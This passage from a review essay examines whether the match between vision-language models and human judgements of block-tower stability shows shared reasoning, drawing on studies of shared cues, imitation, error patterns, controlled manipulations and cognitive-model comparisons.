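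*BOP-ASK* (Bhat, 2026) describes training on a much larger scale, with over 150,000 images and 33 million question-answer pairs about how objects are placed and how to grasp them. The trained models outperformed the baselines and could plan movements and estimate grasps in cluttered scenes. The project also provides a separate test with images from other sources. The questions are about space and handling objects, and they have definite correct answers, so success on them wouldn't show that a model shares people's judgements of what will fall.

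When a model is trained to match human judgements, the number of different images may matter more than the number of judgements per image. Google DeepMind (2025) had a dataset of millions of human judgements about which of several images is the odd one out, but it covered only a few thousand images. Powerful vision models trained directly on it immediately overfitted and lost many of their earlier skills. The researchers instead trained a small add-on to a frozen model and used the result as a stand-in for human judges. The Cubeworld study had only 10,000 human judgements, each of a different tower, but training on them improved the model's agreement with people on photographs it had never trained on.

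Poor vision could also be limiting transfer. *Caption This, Reason That* found that models that struggled to reason directly from an image did markedly better when they reasoned from their own written description of it. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2025) favour a modular approach to physical reasoning because fine-tuning a large model for every new task is expensive and impractical. Giving the Cubeworld-trained models the block positions in the photographs as text would help to show how much of their trouble with the photographs comes from vision.

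## Can a model match people's averages without reasoning as they do?

A model that keeps its match with people on new towers and new questions may still be reaching its answers in a different way. The argument from a good match to a shared way of reasoning goes like this:

1. Across many pictures, the model's answers correlate with the participant averages.
2. The best explanation for this is that the model and people reach their answers by a similar process.
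3. So the model and people probably use a similar process.

A model and people use "a similar process" if they take the same information from a picture and combine it in the same way, whatever they are made of. If they do, changing the picture should affect both sets of answers similarly.

Step 1 is a measurement, so the argument mostly depends on step 2. The correlation has at least three other possible explanations. The model's judgements and people's judgements might both correlate with what really happens to the towers, or both might rely on the same visible cue, such as overhang. The model might also have learned what people tend to say.

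### Shared truth

Suppose the participant averages correlate with the ground truth at 0.6, and the model's answers correlate with it at 0.8. Even if people's errors are uncorrelated with the model's, the model's answers will correlate with the participant averages at 0.48, because both correlate with the ground truth.

We can see why by rescaling the truth (t), the participant averages (h) and the model's answers (m) so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then h = 0.6t + u and m = 0.8t + v, where u and v are the parts that t doesn't predict. The correlation between h and m is the average of their product. Since t² averages 1 and all the products involving u or v average 0, the correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

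The partial correlation is the correlation between the leftover parts, u and v:

r(u, v) = [r(h, m) − r(h, t) × r(m, t)] / √[(1 − r(h, t)²)(1 − r(m, t)²)]

In the example, the numerator is 0.48 − 0.48, so the partial correlation is 0, and the model and people match only because both correlate with the truth. If they had correlated with each other at 0.70 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.22 / 0.48 = 0.46, which would mean that they also shared errors.

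The correlations between models and people in the real data are too high to be explained only by both tracking the truth. The convolutional network that Calabro and colleagues trained on simulated towers correlated at 0.72 with people and 0.51 with the truth, and people correlated with the truth at 0.41. If the truth were all that linked the network's answers to people's, they would correlate at only 0.51 × 0.41 = 0.21, but their partial correlation, controlling for the truth, is 0.65. GPT-4V was right about only 60% of the tower photographs, so its answers correlated with the truth at roughly 0.2. If people's averages correlated with the truth at 0.6, as they did in Lerer and colleagues' smaller sample, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.12 between GPT-4V and people, compared with the estimated 0.43.

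However, these calculations treat the truth as only "stands" or "falls". A tower 1 cm from tipping and one 4 cm from tipping both stand, but a good judge of physics would be less sure about the first. Two judges who measure that distance accurately will agree on which standing towers look risky, and the partial correlation will count this agreement as shared error. A stricter test would also control for how close each tower is to falling.

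### Shared cues

Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Shared Representations of Stability in Humans, Supervised, & Unsupervised Neural Networks*, measured this closeness along with other visible features. They had 81 people judge drawn towers of two to six equal blocks, and each person saw 200 towers of one size. They also used two neural networks, one trained to recognise objects in photographs and the other to reconstruct pictures of towers. Neither had been taught anything about stability. For each tower size, the researchers trained a classifier on 25,000 towers to predict stability from each network's internal activity.

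The classifiers' confidence correlated with the share of people answering "stable" at 0.81 for the first network and 0.80 for the second. To find out what people and the networks had in common, Conwell and colleagues calculated 12 features of each tower, such as its height, its width and several kinds of offset between blocks. The same feature best predicted the answers of people and both networks. It is the largest horizontal distance between any block in the tower and the centre of all the blocks above it. Conwell and colleagues report that it alone explains 91.6% of the variance in people's responses, and 94.7% and 93.9% in the networks'.

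Those percentages probably don't come from straight-line predictions for individual towers. If they did, the correlation between people and the first network would be at least 0.86, but it is 0.81. The percentages may instead come from fitted curves, or from towers grouped by offset. Even so, a single measurement of the picture evidently accounts for much of the match between people and the network.

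The feature is a very good cue, because a tower of equal blocks falls exactly when this distance exceeds half a block's width. A noisy simulation's answers would also depend mainly on this distance. With only two cubes, as in the earlier example, they would depend only on the overhang. So a person who simulates and a network that just measures the overhang could agree almost perfectly on such towers.

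Whether this undermines step 2 depends on how people make the judgement, which psychologists still dispute. If people also judge by the offset, a network that does the same reasons as they do, at least about this question. Conwell and colleagues think people may sometimes rely on such perceptual shortcuts instead of simulating. But they describe people's representations as richer and more flexible than the networks', and don't claim that the networks have learned them. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* says that researchers have tested such networks only in very narrow domains, such as towers of a few coloured cubes, and that it isn't clear whether the networks would work on complex natural scenes.

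### Learned imitation

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' small model learned some of people's mistakes from 10,000 human answers about Cubeworld towers. Large vision-language models learn from far more text and images, including many opinions about what looks wobbly or unsafe. They could learn people's judgements from this material without learning to reason as people do.

*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) recommends new test items, which prevent a model from simply recalling people's answers, so it has to use some information from the picture. The model could still have learned a rule that predicts people's answers, based either on the cues people use or on different cues that correlate with them.

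In a comment on Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers notes that Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, predicted people's answers better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. But when he and his colleagues changed the materials, Centaur often correctly repeated 256 digits in a memory task where people can repeat about seven. In a reaction-time task, it could produce an accurate response with a time of one millisecond, or any other time they asked for.

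*Nature*, which had published Centaur, rejected the critique. Its editor wrote that Centaur's developers had acknowledged it was not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers replies, correctly, that it isn't extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. The result is strong evidence that Centaur doesn't remember digits the way people do, but weaker evidence about how it predicted behavior in the other experiments.

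### From prediction to mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use formal logic to argue that a model's correlation with human behaviour doesn't imply that the model does what humans do, though researchers often write as if it did. The inference fails because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical and always show the same time, though one runs on gears and the other on a microchip, so studying the gears won't tell anyone how the microchip works.

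A model that reasons as people do should correlate with their average judgements. But concluding from such a correlation that a model reasons as people do is a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

Guest and Martin also find researchers inconsistent. If a correlation with people's judgements implied that a model works like a person, any clear sign that it doesn't would force researchers to deny the correlation. Image classifiers show such signs. For example, they can label a picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that nobody can see. Researchers usually respond by proposing better training instead of denying the correlation.

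The three-step argument avoids the formal fallacy because it concludes only that a shared process is probable. A wet street is some evidence of rain, and how much depends on how often the street gets wet for other reasons. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the process is shared) / P(match if it isn't)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model and people share a process, and that a shared process would produce a good match 90% of the time. If different processes would produce a good match 60% of the time, finding one raises the probability of a shared process only to 60%. If they would do so only 5% of the time, it raises the probability to about 95%. On ordinary block towers, a fairly good match is weak evidence of a shared process, because the model and people are judging the same physical outcomes and can use the same cues, which makes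 such a match likely even when their processes differ.

Mayo's idea of severe testing leads to similar advice. By her weakest standard, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that research comparing neural networks with people rarely meets this standard, partly because reviewers prefer papers that report similarities.

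*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to studies it calls prediction-based, in which the pictures differ in many ways at once and the model gets a single score for predicting the responses to all of them. A controlled experiment instead changes one thing to test a hypothesis. Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that rates networks on how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, includes data from a study that compared photographs with line drawings to test how much people rely on shape. But Brain-Score averages the scores over the conditions, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing colour and texture. CogGym has the same weakness for now. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of its experiments contain carefully controlled manipulations that their summary scores don't analyse.

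### In defence of prediction

Many vision researchers think this criticism goes too far. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) argue that the science needs a common way to evaluate models, and that Bowers and his co-authors attack the leading models without producing alternatives. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote Felix Wichmann and co-authors, who write that "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted", but also that prediction without explanation doesn't help understanding.

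Correlation is a reasonable first filter. If a model reasons as people do, its answers should match theirs, so a poor match is evidence against a shared process unless poor vision or an awkward prompt is to blame. Bowers and colleagues don't reject prediction as a test. They point out that controlled experiments also test a model's predictions, but about differences between conditions chosen to test a hypothesis.

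Defenders can also point out that psychologists have relied on correlations to support their own simulation models, and that a shared cue could explain part of those correlations too.

This is a fair point, but there was more evidence for those models, such as successful predictions for new questions and the eye movements in the ball experiment. The simulations also follow explicit steps, so researchers already know how they produce their answers and only have to work out what people do. With a vision-language model, researchers have to work out how the model produces its answers as well.

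### Towers that look worse than they are

The best pictures for telling explanations apart are those for which the explanations predict different judgements. One example is a delicately balanced tower, like the one in Battaglia and colleagues' set, which a judge who knows the truth will call stable but which will fall in a noisy simulation.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) compared people's judgements with those of a physics simulation and several neural networks in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*. They showed people 1,000 drawn towers of four blocks, half of them stable. The simulation estimated each tower's shape from three views, then ran the physics 20 times with random errors and pushes. The neural networks, including a small one called LeNet, learned from pictures labelled with the true outcomes.

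| Judge | Stable towers right | Unstable towers right | All towers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0% | 92.9% | 65.5% |
| Noisy simulation | 40.7% | 99.0% | 70.3% |
| LeNet, 200,000 training pictures | 91.3% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| LeNet, 1,000 training pictures | 68.0% | 69.3% | 68.7% |

The last network was about as accurate as people, but its errors were spread evenly between stable and unstable towers. People and the simulation erred mostly by expecting stable towers to fall.

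The difference was greatest on stable towers built to deceive. In each tower, the blocks above a certain block were centred 40 cm from that block's own centre, and they would have fallen at 50 cm. People and the simulation consistently predicted that these towers would fall, whereas the fully trained LeNet correctly classified 93% of them as stable. Yet Zhang and colleagues concluded that, overall, simulations and networks could predict people's judgements "to a similar degree". Two models can therefore match people about equally well overall and still give opposite answers on a particular kind of tower.

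These results are good evidence that the networks didn't judge towers as people did, but weaker evidence that people simulate. The table also fits a simpler explanation, which is that people are readier to say "fall". They said it about 77% of the towers, compared with 51% for the LeNet with 1,000 training pictures. A standard measure of how well a judge tells two kinds of item apart, regardless of any such leaning, is

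d′ = z(share of unstable towers called "fall") − z(share of stable towers called "fall")

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For people, this is 1.47 − 0.31 = 1.16, and for the network it is 0.50 + 0.47 = 0.97. So the two were about equally good at telling the towers apart. A network that measured the offset and said "fall" well before the true tipping point would make people's kind of mistake without simulating anything.

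Other towers can show whether a judge relies on a crude cue or simulates the tower. In a staircase of three 10 cm cubes, each cube sits 4 cm to the right of the one below. In a zigzag, the middle cube is also 4 cm to the right, but the top cube is directly above the bottom one. Neighbouring cubes are offset by 4 cm in both towers, so a judge who looks only at those offsets will rate the towers equally risky. But the staircase falls because the combined centre of mass of its two upper cubes is 6 cm to the right of the bottom cube's centre, while the zigzag stands because that distance is only 2 cm.

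Conwell and colleagues' feature would also get both of these right, because it takes all the blocks above into account. To distinguish it from simulation, researchers need blocks of different weights or shapes, or a different question, such as which way the tower will fall. They can also distinguish two cues by holding one nearly constant while the other varies. Conwell and colleagues used 400 pictures to do this for the networks, comparing their feature with the largest distance between any block and the centre of the whole tower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their feature scored 0.81 at predicting the classifiers' answers, and the distance scored 0.61. They didn't run this test on people.

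A model could match people's averages on any of these pictures by imitation. If it has learned from enough human answers, it could call a balanced tower unstable because people do.

### The same mistakes

Researchers can also test whether a model agrees with people more than its accuracy alone would produce, for example with Cohen's kappa. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Human-Like Judgments of Stability Emerge from Purely Perceptual Features*, instead generated answers that were right as often as the classifier's but wrong on randomly chosen towers, and correlated these with people's answers. A classifier that matches people better than these generated answers do must make some of the same mistakes as people, or at least do worse on the towers people find hard.

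The classifier based on the object-recognition network correlated with the average person (0.723) almost as strongly as people correlated with the average of the other people (0.726). The comparison with random answers is still necessary because people were right about 94% of two-block towers and 80% of six-block ones, and there are few mistakes to compare when everyone is nearly always right. Conwell and colleagues note that the random answers were easiest to tell from real ones when accuracy was low or intermediate.

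Looking at individual items can also reveal differences that averages hide. *Large scale, high resolution comparison of the core visual object recognition* (2018) compared neural networks with people and monkeys on individual pictures of objects. Every network it tested differed significantly from the humans and monkeys. DiCarlo, who co-wrote the paper, defends common benchmarks, so someone can support benchmarks and still look beyond coarse scores.

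If a model makes the same mistakes as people, that is strong evidence that they don't agree only because both are right. It doesn't show that they reason the same way, because the model could also make those mistakes by relying on the same misleading cue or by imitating people's answers.

### Changing one thing

If a model and people use the same process, an experimental change should affect both in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the number of blocks in the towers without retraining the networks, which had learned only from towers of four. They scored people and models by the percentage of towers they judged correctly.

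| Judge | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |
| Noisy simulation | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| LeNet, 200,000 training pictures | 50.5% | 88.5% | 64.0% |

People and the simulation both did worse on larger towers. LeNet did best on towers of the size it was trained on and no better than chance on the easiest ones.

Conwell and colleagues object that this asks too much of the networks. In their own study, they trained and tested each classifier on towers of a single size, and the classifiers did worse on taller towers, as people did. They add that researchers also adjust the simulation to the task, and Zhang and colleagues did change the strength of its random pushes with the number of blocks. So a failure like LeNet's may come from a narrow training set rather than from a fundamentally different way of judging towers. That explanation would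 be less convincing for a vision-language model trained on all sorts of objects.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studied V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos and doesn't use language. The study measured the model's "surprise" as the difference between its prediction and the video. Given pairs of possible and impossible events, this measure was higher for the impossible one 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark and 66% of the time on GRASP. When the impossible event happened behind another object, V-JEPA's accuracy rose and fell with people's across conditions.

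But an object that vanishes or teleports also produces unusual patterns of motion on the screen, and V-JEPA might have reacted to those. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) therefore flipped the videos or ran them backwards, which keeps the low-level statistics of the motion the same. A left-right flip leaves the physics plausible, while an upside-down or reversed video is implausible if gravity or momentum matters.

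On GRASP, V-JEPA responded as it should if it understood gravity and inertia, showing surprise at the upside-down and reversed videos but not at the left-right flips. On IntPhys, where it had earlier scored 98%, it showed the opposite pattern and so failed the test. Hu and colleagues conclude that the earlier claims were too strong. Their test doesn't show what V-JEPA was using instead, and they are still collecting data for the detailed comparison with people.

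The same method would work for vision-language models. For instance, researchers could show people and the model the same tower with and without a counterweight, then compare how much people's average and the model's answer change. If the changes matched, a cue that the counterweight leaves the same could not explain the match. The match would be less informative if the model had learned from many similar experiments.

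### Time and the length of reasoning

Response times can also help to tell mental processes apart, as they did in the experiment with the gears. Conwell and colleagues tested what people can judge at a glance by showing them towers for a quarter of a second and giving them 1.5 seconds to answer. Accuracy was still 66% to 77%, depending on the height of the tower, compared with 80% to 94% without a time limit. People may use the extra time to run a simulation, or just to look more carefully at the offsets.

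A vision-language model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, since its speed depends on the hardware. For models that write out their reasoning, researchers can count the tokens instead. In classic visual search tasks, when a combination of features defines the target, current models write more as the number of objects grows, much as people take longer. However, each additional object slows people more when the target is absent, but lengthens the models' reasoning more when the target is present. The same searches are harder for both, but the models probably don't search the way people do.

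For towers, researchers could check whether a model writes more when the blocks would take longer to fall or more of them would move, even when the answer is equally obvious. Longer responses in those cases would fit step-by-step simulation better than reading off an offset. But a model may write more just because it is less certain, and the written steps may not be what produced the answer. If the model simulates the fall before it writes anything, the number of tokens won't show it.

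### Inside the model

Researchers can also look for the reasoning process directly. The probes of Qwen3-VL found information about stability inside the model but did not show whether the model used it. Researchers can test this by intervening on a model's internal activity.

Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of an object-recognition network with activity from people's brains, recorded while they looked at the same picture and converted mathematically to fit the network. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, which Sexton and Love took as evidence that brains and networks represent objects similarly. Bowers and colleagues point out that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in the other. They also argue that the conversion could have turned the brain's information about shape into the network's information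 about texture, so the network could use the brain activity even if brains and networks represent objects differently.

With towers, a researcher could find the part of the model's activity that seems to represent the offset, increase it, and see whether the model becomes more likely to output "fall". If it does, the model probably uses the offset. Testing whether people also use it requires separate experiments, because nobody can edit a participant's brain activity as precisely.

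### Comparing models of the mind

Explicit cognitive models can help answer this question because each one specifies a possible process. The psychologists' simulation and a model based on visible features can each be used to predict both people's answers and a vision-language model's. If the simulation better predicts people's answers but the feature-based model better predicts the vision-language model's, then people and the vision-language model probably reach their answers differently, even if those answers correlate well.

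Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used a cognitive model in another way. They asked vision-language models to rate how similar 360 pictures of rocks were, two at a time, and turned the 64,620 ratings into a map on which similar rocks are close together. They did not stop at correlating these ratings with people's. They put the map into an established theory of how people categorise, which says that people compare a new object with examples they remember. The similarity between two objects is

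s = exp(−c × d)

where d is their distance on the map and c sets how fast similarity fades. Suppose c is 1, and a new rock is at distance 1 from the only remembered example of category A and distance 2 from the only example of category B. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.14. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of choosing A is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.14), or 73%.

Sanders and colleagues used this method to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout gave better predictions than a map from people's own similarity ratings. The human map was noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that the models capture human similarity judgements better than people's own ratings can. It does show that the models' ratings contain information about similarity that helps explain what people do in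 a different task, which a correlation between ratings can't show.

However, the categorisations in this study came from the theory, not the vision-language model, which might categorise rocks differently if asked. The same caution would apply if the tower simulation predicted a vision-language model's answers very well. The model might be simulating the towers, or it might have learned to predict the answers of people who simulate them.
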